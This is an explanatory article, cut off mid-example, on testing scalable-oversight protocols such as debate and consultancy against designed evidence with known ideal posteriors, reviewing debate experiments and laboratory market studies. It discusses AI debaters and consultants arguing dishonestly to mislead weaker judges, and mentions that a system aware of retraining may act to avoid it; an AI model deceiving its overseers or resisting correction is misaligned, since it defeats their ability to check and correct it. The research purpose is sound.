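# Testing scalable oversight protocols where the ideal answer is known by construction

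## Why debate, consultancy and amplification are hard to test

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that know or can do more than the people responsible for them. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) describe the goal as supervision that stays reliable after models reach and pass human level. Researchers have proposed several ways to provide it, but these are hard to test because they are meant for situations where nobody can look up the right answer. Experimental economics offers a way around this.

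Most supervision of language models today relies on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind of answer they rate highly. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. When they cannot, training only makes the model sound truthful, as Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, give the example of an AI system that drafts legal contracts several thousand pages long. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to confirm that one such contract did what the client wanted, and training the system would require verdicts on many of them.

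An oversight protocol is a set of rules by which a weaker judge uses the output of stronger AI systems to reach a verdict. The judge may be a person or a less capable AI model.

### Debate, consultancy and amplification

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a zero-sum game. Both debaters see a question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements, and the judge names a winner. In the paper's everyday example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, and the judge leans towards Bob because Bali sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one side no longer expects another statement to change the judge's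 mind.

In this example, the judge follows one line of objection and reply instead of comparing all the possible holidays. That line is informative because each debater had a reason to pick the strongest objection available. In a more extreme example from Irving and colleagues, Alice states how many primes there are below some enormous number, and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half is false too, and Bob points to that half. Alice splits it again, Bob points again, and after enough rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check. This argument assumes flawless players. For ordinary questions and judges, debate relies on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

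In consultancy, one AI system argues for one answer, which may be wrong, to a judge who can question it. The judge is like a homeowner with a leak who asks a single roofer whether the whole roof needs replacing. Only the roofer has inspected the roof. The roofer may recommend a new one because the old one is finished or because new roofs pay better, and the homeowner can only ask questions and listen to the answers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one chatbot's answer is in much the same position.

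Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a baseline for measuring debate. They assign the consultant an answer at random, so it argues for the wrong one half the time, and they describe this as a worst-case version of RLHF. They acknowledge that it is harsher than ordinary use, since a real model may be right far more than half the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) does not make the consultant argue for wrong answers, so that consultancy's only handicap in the comparison is the lack of a critic.

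Amplification splits a hard question into easier ones, has helpers answer them and combines the answers. A couple wondering whether they can afford to move to another town might ask one friend what the mortgage would cost, another what the commute would cost and a third what their present house would sell for. None of the friends needs a view on the move itself. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) turns this into a training method. A person takes a question, asks several copies of an AI system subquestions and works out an answer from the replies. The system then learns to produce that combined answer directly, which makes it a better helper for the next, harder round. The process uses no external measure of a good answer. The only standard is how the person chooses the subquestions and combines the replies, so a mistake there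 would enter the training data undetected.

### A failure that nobody would see

Suppose a debate leads a judge to approve a contract with a fault buried on page 2,000. The record of the debate would look the same if the contract were sound, and a researcher studying it has no better access to the fault than the judge had. This matters more if developers rely on the verdicts. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau et al., 2025) outlines how debate could support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. Such an argument is only as strong as the evidence that debate works where humans cannot efficiently judge a system's actions themselves.

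Researchers therefore run their tests on tasks where somebody knows the answer but the judge does not. Bowman and colleagues develop a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. It uses tasks on which a model is more capable than ordinary participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and experts then mark the result. In Cotra's illustration, people with no medical training try to get sound medical advice from a language model without consulting clinicians or the medical literature. Christiano and colleagues moved further from real use by testing amplification on small computational puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, with a hand-written program in place of the human. They chose these puzzles because a computer can generate the correct answers, which they say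 is not possible for the tasks they care about in the long run.

These substitutes have weaknesses. Human judges may already know the answer, and an AI judge may have seen it in training, which *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) treats as contamination that an experiment has to control for. Shah and colleagues think the main difficulty is imitating the gap between a human and a superhuman system. Hiding information from the judge imitates only a gap in knowledge, whereas a future system may also reason and argue better than its overseers. A less capable model can serve as the judge, but it may follow arguments too poorly to give a useful signal. Tasks are also hard to choose, because ordinary feedback is enough for easy ones and current systems may make no progress on hard ones.

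An answer key also shows only whether a verdict was right, so it can't be used to distinguish between the possible causes of a wrong one. The judge may have misread good evidence, or a debater may have withheld the decisive passage. All the evidence that anyone had may also have pointed to the wrong answer, in which case no protocol could have led the judge to the right one.

### A question the experimenter builds

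Experimental economists faced a similar problem when they studied whether market prices, or the reports of advisers, combine information scattered among many people. Nobody can say what a price in a real stock market should have been yesterday, because nobody knows what every trader knew. So the economists built small markets in the laboratory, where they chose the hidden fact, who would receive which clue and how reliable each clue would be. They could then calculate what a person holding every clue should believe.

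In this method, the state is the hidden fact, and the prior is the probability of each possible state before any evidence arrives. A signal is a piece of evidence about the state, drawn with known probabilities and shown to particular participants. The signal structure specifies the possible states, their priors, the signals and who sees which. The posterior is the probability of an answer after updating on the evidence with Bayes' rule. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) uses the same concepts in a theory of AI oversight, where an AI agent receives a signal about an uncertain state and then acts.

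Take the simplest case. Out of sight, an experimenter tosses a fair coin to decide whether a sealed box is red or blue inside. An AI system receives a card that reads "red" or "blue", and the card matches the box 70% of the time. The judge sees neither the box nor the card. Over 100 rounds, the expected counts are these:

| | Card reads "red" | Card reads "blue" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box is red | 35 | 15 | 50 |
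| Box is blue | 15 | 35 | 50 |

The card reads "red" in 50 rounds, and in 35 of those the box is red. Anyone who sees a "red" card should therefore give red a probability of 35/50, or 70%. Bayes' rule is the same count written as a formula. It takes the probability of being in a given state and seeing the signal, and divides it by the total probability of seeing the signal:

P(red | "red" card) = (0.7 × 0.5) / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70

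The posterior equals the card's reliability here only because the coin was fair. Suppose instead that only one box in five is red. Of 100 boxes, the 20 red ones produce 14 "red" cards and the 80 blue ones produce 24. The posterior for red after a "red" card is then 14/38, about 37%, so the box is still more likely to be blue. A judge who learns that the card reads "red" and reports 70% because cards are right 70% of the time is off by 33 percentage points. On a natural question, such an error would be very hard to measure.

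### The true state and the ideal posterior

An experimenter who has built the question can mark the judge's verdict against the true state (the actual colour of the box) or against the ideal posterior. The ideal posterior is what someone would believe if they had every participant's signals and applied Bayes' rule without error. With a single card, it is the belief of a careful person who has seen the card.

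The two standards often conflict. With the fair coin, the ideal posterior puts 70% on the true colour in about 70 rounds out of 100. In the other 30 it puts 70% on the false colour, because the card was wrong and no other evidence corrected it.

If a protocol works perfectly, the judge always ends up knowing what the card says and weighs it correctly, but still names the right colour only 70% of the time. The remaining errors come from the card, though somebody who marked the verdicts against the true state alone might conclude that the protocol fails in three cases out of ten and look for the fault in the debaters. If the judge instead scored 60%, ten points of the shortfall would be due to the protocol and thirty to the card. Since guessing would already give 50%, such a protocol would have delivered half of the improvement that the evidence allowed. A reader given only the 60% figure could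 not work this out.

Luck also distorts the scoring of individual verdicts. Suppose the card reads "blue" but the box is red. One judge reports a 30% chance of red, as the evidence warrants, while another, after listening to an eloquent debater, reports 90%. The second judge scores better against the true state but is off by 60 points against the ideal posterior, which the first judge matches exactly. Comparison with the ideal posterior is more useful for evaluating the protocol, because a box whose card reads "blue" is red only three times in ten. The luck would average out over enough rounds, but rounds with human judges take time and money, and using the ideal posterior removes this source of luck from every round.

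Irving and colleagues mention the extreme case of a coin that nobody ever reveals, where two debaters cannot usefully argue over whether it landed heads. If we score such a debate against the true state, it does no better than chance and looks worthless, but a judge who reports the ideal posterior of 50% has made no mistake. Scoring against the ideal posterior also fits the field's stated aim. Shah and colleagues want human feedback to be as good as it would be if the person understood all the AI system's reasons for its output and had unlimited time to reflect. That standard depends on what the system knows, which may fall short of the truth, and the ideal posterior is a version of it that an experimenter can calculate.

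No way of handling the existing evidence beats the ideal posterior on average, so a judge's distance from it measures what a better protocol could recover. A judge who is wrong 30% of the time is still a poor safeguard, however well the judge reasons, and a developer deciding whether to rely on a verdict should care about that error rate. Lowering it would require better evidence. The comparison with the ideal posterior is fair only if the judge knows the prior and the reliability of the signals. A judge who was never told that only one box in five is red cannot be faulted for answering 70%. Shah and colleagues' reservation about hidden information applies to cards as well, because a designed signal creates a gap in knowledge between the AI system and the judge but not a gap in reasoning.

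### Information design and the Alignment Project

Participants in a real protocol may also have reasons to slant what they pass on. Information design, a branch of economics, studies what an informed party will choose to reveal and how the rules of the exchange change that choice. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has asked researchers to connect this theory to debate through its Alignment Project, an international fund it launched in July 2025. The institute's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* agenda lists several branches of the theory. Cheap talk concerns messages that nobody can check and that don't directly reduce the sender's payoff. Disclosure concerns verifiable messages, where the sender can withhold evidence but cannot misstate it. Persuasion concerns a sender who shapes the evidence a receiver will see to steer the receiver's decision.

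Debate experiments already mix these forms. In Michael and colleagues' design, debaters write free text, which is close to cheap talk, and can also reveal short quotations from a story that the judge has not read. The software certifies that the quotations are verbatim, so a debater can leave out an awkward passage but cannot alter it. The questions in the agenda include how an AI system's best choice of what to reveal interacts with debate, and under what assumptions debate fails. Most economic models treat the sender's goals as fixed but, according to the agenda, developers can change an AI system's goals by training it, and a system aware of this may act to avoid the change.

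The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* lists Bergemann and Morris among the first recipients of funding. In one example from their paper with Koh, a weak monitor that cannot observe the state sets the permissions or rewards of a stronger system. Heckett (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, models debate as a game in which a true scenario determines the moves open to each debater, and examines which rule for choosing the winner leads to good decisions. Both theoretical works derive how agents would behave given certain goals and beliefs, but do not test whether actual people and models behave that way. The institute's *Cognitive Science* agenda, written for the same funding programme, calls for trials of oversight protocols with human participants, preceded by small studies of how to design such trials well.

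## Deciding whether a labelled question set is enough

Most published tests of oversight protocols use a labelled question set, a collection of questions with an answer key, usually written for some other purpose. A labelled set is easier to set up than a designed environment such as the sealed box, and it contains real text and problems.

The experimenter still has to make sure the judge knows less than the debaters. Researchers have done this by hiding a text from the judge, choosing questions only experts can answer, or using code and logic problems that a computer can mark but a weak judge finds hard.

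### A story that the judge has not read

Much of the early evidence on debate comes from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Some people had unlimited time to answer the questions, and others had only 45 seconds with the text. Debate researchers take the questions that the first group got right and most of the second group got wrong, and keep the correct option and the most tempting wrong one. The texts they use are old science-fiction stories, so general knowledge is little help to a judge who has not read them.

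Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, as both debaters and judges. A debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation from a story about 28,000 characters long. The judge gave a probability for each answer before the first speech and after every round, and chose when to stop. The 413 sessions included 154 debates between humans, in which judges picked the right answer 84% of the time, and 96 consultancies with a human consultant, in which they picked it 74% of the time. If the two protocols were equally good, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in 25 (p = 0.04).

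The advantage disappeared when GPT-4 did the arguing. Judges were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies. GPT-4 often repeated quotations it had already used, and it was bad at persuading judges of wrong answers. When it argued for a wrong answer as a consultant, judges still chose the right one 87% of the time, compared with 60% when the consultant was human.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better arguments from AI debaters by having GPT-4-Turbo write 16 candidate arguments for each turn and a model that had not read the story pick the most persuasive one. Twenty-one human judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. They were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. In a separate run on 24 questions, people who saw only the question and the two answers scored 60%. AI judges scored 76%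 with debate, 54% with consultancy and 48% unaided. Making the debaters more persuasive improved the AI judges' accuracy, but making the consultants more persuasive reduced it.

### Questions beyond the judge's expertise

Sandwiching requires questions that experts can answer and the judge cannot. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* explains that if a protocol raises non-experts to expert level, this is evidence that experts using the same protocol could supervise systems beyond their own level. That conclusion is an extrapolation, since nobody can mark answers beyond expert level. Repeatable tests of this kind are also difficult to set up, which is why a story hidden from the judge became a common stand-in for real expertise.

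Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tried to cover more kinds of gap between judge and debater. They took 128 questions from each of nine sets and made about 5 million model calls. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and the judges were the same model and three weaker ones. On three sets, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. On the other six, which included university exam questions, school mathematics, formal logic and questions about images, the judge and debaters saw the same material.

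Debate beat consultancy on text questions both when the article was hidden from the judge and when nothing was hidden, but whether it beat a judge answering alone depended on what the judge could see. When the article was hidden, debate helped every judge except the weakest. On the five text-only sets with nothing hidden, it clearly helped only GPT-3.5 (p = 0.037). The difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro could have been due to chance (p = 0.1), and the weakest judge and Gemini 1.5 Pro both did better without debate.

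Harder questions have not made debate look better. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used three sets of expert-level questions and looked only at cases where two strong models disagreed and one of them was right. After a standard debate, weaker judges were right 49.2% of the time, which is about chance. When the strong models could change their answers and worked together to find the source of their disagreement, the figure rose to 62.1%. This comparison assumes that the models honestly try to find the truth, and Jiang and colleagues accept that a dishonest model would threaten both protocols.

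A test of this kind can also fail because the models' arguments are too weak. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two pilot studies in which five judges with no programming experience had to say which of two outputs a short program would produce. They were right in eight of ten debates in each pilot, but in all ten consultancies in the first pilot and nine of ten in the second.

The researchers concluded that the setting was invalid, so these numbers are weaker evidence against debate than they seem. To imitate a superhuman system, they needed a consultant that could fool a non-programmer, and they didn't have one. For example, one program counted the sentences in "Hello world" that begin with the word "I". The consultant assigned to defend the wrong answer, 1, appealed to the program's abstract and metaphorical logic, and the judge wasn't fooled. On easy questions, the models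 knew the right answer and either argued badly against it or refused to. On harder ones, the models defending the right answer made mistakes too.

### Code and logic that a computer can mark

*When does debate help a weak judge?* by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal summarises experiments reported in full in their *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, from May 2026. A strong model proposes a solution to a problem. A second copy of the model, the critic, agrees or disagrees and gives reasons. A weaker model, which can see the problem and the whole solution, then judges whether the solution is correct. The problems were 976 programming-contest tasks and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one.

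They scored the judges by macro-F1 because accuracy can flatter a judge who approves everything. For each verdict, "correct" and "incorrect", F1 combines precision (the share of such verdicts that were right) with recall (the share of such solutions that the judge identified):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the judge's F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect" solutions. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct and the judge approves all 100. Its accuracy is 70%, but its macro-F1 is only 0.41, because its F1 is 0.82 for "correct" and zero for "incorrect".

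Debate raised macro-F1 by 15.7 percentage points over consultancy when Claude Opus 4.5 judged Opus 4.6, and by 14.0 points when Gemini 3 Flash judged Gemini 3.1 Pro. When a smaller Qwen3.5 model judged a larger one, the gain was 14.0 points with the main prompt and 7.3 with a simpler prompt. In the other two pairings, the changes were +1.4 and −0.2 points, which could easily be chance.

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the other two it was no better, and the judges did less checking of their own when there was a critic. When gpt-oss-20B was the judge, the share of its correct verdicts that involved such checking fell from 67–82% in the formats without a critic to 16–31% with one. Later rounds of argument made almost no difference. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the critic's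 opening message reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate in 94–99% of cases. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairings are too few to establish a general law.

### Why the results differ

Results depend partly on whether the judge can see the evidence. A judge who has not read the story starts near 50% accuracy, and almost any relevant quotation will help. The protocol therefore raises accuracy by supplying evidence, whether or not the arguments add anything. Khan and colleagues separated these effects by testing AI judges on quotations and arguments alone. Compared with having both, judges did worse with arguments alone and better with quotations alone. Kenton and colleagues also found that every judge did best when given the article. On QuALITY, then, much of debate's benefit seems to come from finding the right passage.

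When the judge can see everything, the debaters have to improve its reasoning instead. Khan and colleagues tested this with GPT-4 debaters and a weaker judge, Claude 2, and found no improvement. They thought Claude 2 was too weak at weighing arguments. They add that a judge that knows as much as the debaters can also ignore the debate and answer from its own knowledge. Jiang and colleagues, like Shah and colleagues, doubt that hidden information is a good stand-in for a gap in ability.

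The second reason is how the consultant gets its answer. A judge who always believes the consultant scores 50% if the experimenter makes the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time, but 80% if the consultant chooses its own answer and is right 80% of the time. A debate protocol with 76% accuracy would beat the first version by 26 points and lose to the second by 4, though neither the debate nor the judge has changed. *Empirical Progress on Debate* reports something close to this for Khan and colleagues' AI judges, which believed the consultant about 90% of the time.

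Kenton and colleagues tested both versions. When consultants chose their own answers, judges were as accurate as with debate on most tasks, and more accurate on tasks where an article was hidden from them. But judges found the consultant just as convincing when its choice was wrong as when it was right. In the matching form of debate, one debater chose its answer and the other had to oppose it. Judges then rejected far more of the wrong choices, but also somewhat more of the right ones. A developer who wants the most correct verdicts today might prefer the consultant, but one who plans to train a system on the verdicts should care more about the wrong answers that judges accept, because training would reinforce them.

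The May 2026 experiments tested debate under the two conditions least favourable to it, visible evidence and a consultant who defended its own answer. Debate still showed gains in three pairings, which is stronger evidence for it than another success with a hidden story would be.

### What a label leaves out

An answer key does not show how confident the judge should have been. Researchers can partly address this by checking calibration, meaning whether a judge who reports 70% confidence is right about 70% of the time. Michael and colleagues found that judges of human debates who reported at least 95% confidence were right only 88% of the time. These judges were overconfident as a group, but the figure does not show which verdicts warranted less confidence given the evidence.

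A judge can even be perfectly calibrated and waste most of the evidence. Imagine 100 debates between answers A and B. In half of them the transcript warrants a 90% probability for A, and in the other half 30%. A cautious judge reports 60% for A every time. Compare this judge with an ideal reader, an imagined judge who sees only the transcript, knows the rules and the participants' strategies, and applies Bayes' rule:

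| Probability of A that the transcript warrants | Debates | A is right | Cautious judge picks A and is right | Ideal reader is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 45 | 45 | 45 (picks A) |
| 30% | 50 | 15 | 15 | 35 (picks B) |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 60 | 80 |

A is right in 60 debates out of 100, so the cautious judge is perfectly calibrated. A researcher with only the answer key would see 60% accuracy and could not tell that the same transcripts supported 80%.

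Khan and colleagues estimate the room for improvement by comparing each protocol with a judge who can read the full story. They divide the protocol's gain over an unaided judge by the full-story judge's gain, and find that debate recovers about 60% of the gap. This measure is useful, but its upper limit is one model's performance with the story, and a better reader might have done better.

A label also can't show how much evidence reached the transcript. Michael and colleagues counted the quoted text and found that debates revealed 3.5% of the story on average and consultancies 5.8%, although judges did better with debate. The amount of text is therefore a poor guide to the amount of evidence. Both research teams also read the transcripts that led to wrong verdicts. In 67% of the debates that judges got wrong in Khan and colleagues' experiment, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations.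 In 74% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant.

This kind of reading is slow and depends on the researcher's opinion of which passage was decisive. It also misses lucky verdicts. If a judge learns nothing from 20 debates and guesses, about 10 of the guesses will be right, and nobody will examine them.

Khan and colleagues point out that in consultancy, a judge who asks for evidence against the consultant's answer and gets none cannot easily tell whether none exists or the consultant is hiding it. How suspicious the judge should be depends on how often a dishonest consultant would have something to hide. An experimenter who has designed the signals can calculate this frequency, which an answer key does not contain.

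The judge may also have known the answer already. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports judges' accuracy both before and after the debate. GPT-5.2 was right 90.4% of the time after the debate, but it had already been right 84.9% of the time before it. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop was not statistically significant.

Human judges improved from 41.3% to 57.6%. This is less impressive than it looks, because judges who ignored the debate and tossed a coin would have risen to about 50%. Recording beliefs beforehand is easy with any labelled set, so this weakness is the simplest to fix.

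Finally, a label does not show whether a mistake was reasonable, and sometimes the label itself is wrong or arguable. Michael and colleagues asked their debaters to rate the official answers, and the debaters called 10% of them arguable and about 3% wrong or probably wrong. The researchers therefore estimated that even a judge with full access to the story would score about 92.5%.

Kenton and colleagues examined 24 debates that their strongest judge got wrong. The judge's own logical errors caused 11 of the 12 failures on formal logic. In six of the 12 failures on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the dishonest debater exploited an ambiguity in the question.

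Bad reasoning can also produce a correct final answer. Elasky and colleagues held pilot debates on mathematics problems and found that models often reached the right answer through nonsensical steps, even on olympiad problems from the previous few months. If a critic exposes such a step and persuades the judge to reject the answer, the judge is marked wrong even though the fault is real.

### What labelled questions offer

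Labelled questions contain difficulties that an experimenter would not think to design. In one of Elasky and colleagues' programming tasks, the program had to build a tree (a branching diagram) with *n* points in which the sizes of all the subtrees add up to *s*. The smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, when all the other points hang directly from the root, but the proposer's program rejected a request only if *s* was smaller than *n*. The judge, working alone, tried the examples supplied with the task and approved the program. The critic pointed out the correct minimum and suggested trying *n* = 3 and *s* = 3. The judge worked out that three points need a total of at least 5, saw that the program would accept an impossible request, and rejected the program.

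In this case, the critic reduced a hard problem to a small one that the judge could check, which is how debate is supposed to work. A message about the colour of a card involves no such reduction, because the judge can understand it without following any reasoning.

In another task, the critic correctly objected that the program gave the wrong output for *n* = 0, and the decisive evidence was in the transcript. The judge drew up a table of checks, listed a special case for zero that was not in the program, and used it to dismiss the objection with high confidence. An experiment with cards could show that a judge gives too little weight to a message, but it would be unlikely to produce this mistake.

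Labelled questions also give an error rate on a recognisable task. A developer who wants to use debate to check computer programs needs to know how many bad programs the judge will approve, and a test on real programs gives a much better estimate of this than a test on coloured boxes.

### Choosing between them

The choice should depend on what the experiment is meant to establish. A labelled set is enough to show that one protocol produces more right verdicts than another on a certain kind of task, provided that judges answer both before and after the protocol, someone checks a sample of the answer key, and the side defending the wrong answer can win. If judges nearly always detect a dishonest consultant, as they did in the New York University pilots, the models or the questions need changing before protocols are compared. Elasky and colleagues recommend starting with a small labelled sample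 of the intended task to find out whether the critic is a better classifier than the judge and whether the judge checks what the critic says.

A designed environment is necessary for claims about how well the judge used the evidence. Such claims address whether the judge was as confident as the transcript warranted, whether a debater withheld something decisive, and how much of the possible improvement the protocol delivered. Answering these questions requires the ideal posterior, which an answer key does not supply, no matter how many labelled questions it covers.

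If anyone is going to rely on the protocol, it should be tested on both labelled questions and a designed version, with the models, rules and instructions kept as similar as possible. If judges do badly with consultancy on the labelled questions, the designed version can show whether they are trusting the consultant too much. If they are, the experimenter can change the instructions until the judges' beliefs come close to the ideal, then go back to the labelled questions with the new instructions. If accuracy there does not improve, the remaining problem is probably something the designed version left out, such as arguments the judge cannot follow.

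## Designing the hidden state and who knows what

To build a designed test, the experimenter first specifies the signal structure. This choice can matter as much as the choice of protocol. In experiments modelled on trials, for example, adversarial procedure did better than inquisitorial procedure under one signal structure and worse under another. The main decisions are these:

| Decision | Options | What it tests |
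|---|---|---|
| Do all the signals together settle the answer? | They settle it, or they leave doubt | Whether the evidence reaches the judge; if doubt remains, also whether the judge is too confident |
| Are the signals independent? | Separate draws, or overlapping evidence | Whether the judge counts the same evidence twice |
| Who holds each signal? | One party, or several | Whether a party can keep evidence from the judge |
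| What does the judge see? | Nothing, a private signal, other people's verdicts, or all the evidence | Whether the judge needs information or help with reasoning |
| How many steps of reasoning about others' knowledge does the answer take? | None, one, or more | Whether participants can learn from what others do or fail to do |
| Does the experimenter announce the structure? | Fully, partly, or not at all | Whether participants can use known rules, or have to discover them |

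### Three possible values and two clues

The classic design comes from *Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information in Laboratory Security Markets*, a 1983 working paper by the economists Plott and Sunder, published in 1988. In one of their markets, 12 students traded a security that was equally likely to pay 50, 240 or 490 francs, an experimental currency, at the end of each round. Before trading, half the students received a clue ruling out one of the two false values, and the other half received a clue ruling out the other. If the true value was 50, six traders knew it was not 240 and six knew it was not 490. No trader knew the value, but any two with different clues could have worked it out together. Everyone knew the clues were split this way, but not who held which.

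Traders couldn't show each other their clues, so information could spread only through offers and prices. Plott and Sunder compared the prices with three predictions.

Under full pooling, which economists call rational expectations, traders behave as if each knew every clue, so the price equals the true value.

If traders use only their own information, each one averages the two values that the clue leaves open:

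- "Not 50": (240 + 490) / 2 = 365
- "Not 240": (50 + 490) / 2 = 270
- "Not 490": (50 + 240) / 2 = 145

The price rises to whatever the most optimistic traders will pay. When the true value is 50, nobody has the clue "not 50", so the most optimistic traders are those who have the clue "not 240", and the price is 270.

In the worst-case model, traders pay no more than the lowest value that their clue allows. That is 240 for a trader who holds "not 50" and 50 for everyone else. The three models therefore predict these prices:

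| True value | Clues in the market | Full pooling | Own information only | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | "Not 240" and "not 490" | 50 | 270 | 50 |
| 240 | "Not 50" and "not 490" | 240 | 365 | 240 |
| 490 | "Not 50" and "not 240" | 490 | 365 | 240 |

Full pooling and the worst case give the same price in two of the three rows. If a market settles at 240 when the security is worth 240, it may have pooled its information perfectly, or its traders may be very cautious. Only rounds with a true value of 490 can separate these explanations. Changing the three values would not fix this, because the worst-case price is always the true value unless the true value is the highest. An experimenter who calculates the rival predictions in advance will know to include enough rounds with the highest value.

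Corgnet, Deck and colleagues (2020), in *Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information*, explain how traders could reach the full-pooling price. Suppose the true value is 50. A trader with "not 240" would pay up to 270 and can work out that anyone with "not 50" would pay up to 365. If nobody buys at prices between 270 and 365, the trader can infer that nobody holds "not 50", so the value must be 50.

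### What Plott and Sunder found

The market described above was one of Plott and Sunder's series C markets, in which the security paid every trader the same amount. The traders took several rounds to learn. When the true value was 490, the average price was 291 in round 1, 256 in round 9, 348 in round 11 and 449 in round 12. In another market with the same three values, the average price in the last round at each value was 50, 240 and 489. Plott and Sunder measured how far prices were from each prediction in the last round at each value. Across the three series C markets, the average error was 27, 5 and 0 francs for full pooling, and 83, 50 and 83 for the worst case.

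In series A, the security paid different traders different amounts. In one market, the same state paid some traders 70 francs and others 230. Full pooling predicted prices less accurately than the own-information model in seven of the eight markets. On average, traders captured only 47% of the available gains from trade, meaning the extra payments they could have earned if each security had ended up with whoever valued it most. Experience didn't help the traders who had priced the security almost perfectly in series C, who captured 8% of the gains in a later series A market.

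Series B kept the different payments but replaced the single security with three, each paying in only one state. Full pooling again gave the best price predictions, and traders captured about 90% of the gains. In the abstract of the 1988 published version, Plott and Sunder note that rational expectations theory had predicted the same performance in all three series.

They suspected that the difference came from what traders could infer about each other's motives. In series A, someone offering to sell cheaply might have had bad news or might have been due a low payment. In series B, a trader who knew that state *x* had not occurred also knew that the *x* security was worthless to everyone, and could offer it for sale without risk. Other traders could then treat the offer as a clue. The first action was an offer of this kind in 12 of 18 rounds, compared with about four expected by chance.

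A judge has a similar problem with an AI system that argues for "red". The argument may reflect the system's card or the side it was assigned, and the judge can interpret it only by knowing how the system chose its position. But the market evidence for this explanation is thin. Series B and C together contained only five markets, and Corgnet and colleagues later failed to replicate the results.

### Evidence that leaves doubt

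In Plott and Sunder's markets, the ideal posterior always puts 100% on the true value. This makes scoring easy, because any error must come from how the clues were shared or used. It also makes overconfidence hard to detect, since a judge who jumps to certainty as soon as the evidence leans one way will often look perfect. To test confidence, the experimenter needs signals that leave some doubt even for someone who holds all of them.

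In Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt's urn experiment, published in 1997, the experimenter picks one of two urns at random. Urn A contains two balls marked *a* and one marked *b*, and urn B contains one marked *a* and two marked *b*. Participants take turns drawing a ball from the chosen urn, looking at it in private, putting it back and announcing which urn they think it came from. Each participant hears the earlier guesses but sees only their own draw.

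Each *a* doubles the odds of urn A and each *b* halves them. If *k* is the number of *a* draws minus the number of *b* draws, then

P(urn A | all draws) = 1 / (1 + 2^(−*k*))

Suppose six people draw *a*, *a*, *b*, *b*, *b*, *b*. The first two announce "A". The third has drawn a *b* but can infer two *a* draws from the guesses, so *k* is 1 and urn A has a probability of 2/3. The third person therefore says "A", and would have said the same after drawing an *a*. The fourth person learns nothing from this guess, so they are in the same position and also say "A", as do the fifth and sixth. This is an information cascade, in which people have good reason to follow earlier guesses and their guesses stop revealing their own evidence. All six say "A", although the six draws together give urn B a probability of 80%.

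The loss in this example comes from the rule that people announce their verdict but not the ball they drew. A researcher who checked each person's reasoning would find no mistakes. The same could happen in an amplification protocol if each helper read the earlier helpers' conclusions before giving its own.

Shachat and Srinivasan (2022) report in *Informational Price Cascades and Non-Aggregation of Asymmetric Information in Experimental Asset Markets* that Anderson and Holt's experiment and several later ones confirmed that cascades stop people from pooling their information. Shachat and Srinivasan put signals of the same strength into a market where eight traders dealt in an asset that would pay either one dollar or nothing. The experimenters drew eight chips from an urn, and each chip indicated the right payment with probability 2/3. If five chips indicated a dollar and three indicated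 nothing, the asset would be worth 80 cents. Depending on the session, each chip was visible to one trader, four traders or all eight. The total evidence, and therefore the ideal price, did not depend on how many traders saw each chip.

When only one trader saw each chip, prices did not correlate with the value the evidence supported. In many sessions, the price settled early and stayed there, even after a new asset replaced the old one. When four traders saw each chip, prices reflected some of the evidence. Revealing all the chips early also helped prices reflect the evidence.

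This suggests that evidence is easier to lose when only one party has it. When several parties have it, one can reveal what another would prefer to hide. But the experiment doesn't isolate this effect, because spreading each chip among four traders also meant that each trader saw four chips instead of one. An oversight experiment could separate the two effects by comparing a version in which only one debater holds two cards with one in which both debaters hold the same two.

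### Evidence that overlaps

Suppose two AI systems each tell a judge, truthfully, that they have a "red" card for the sealed box, with 70% reliability and a fair coin as before. If the cards are separate draws, the probability of red is

(0.7 × 0.7) / (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.49 / 0.58 = 84%

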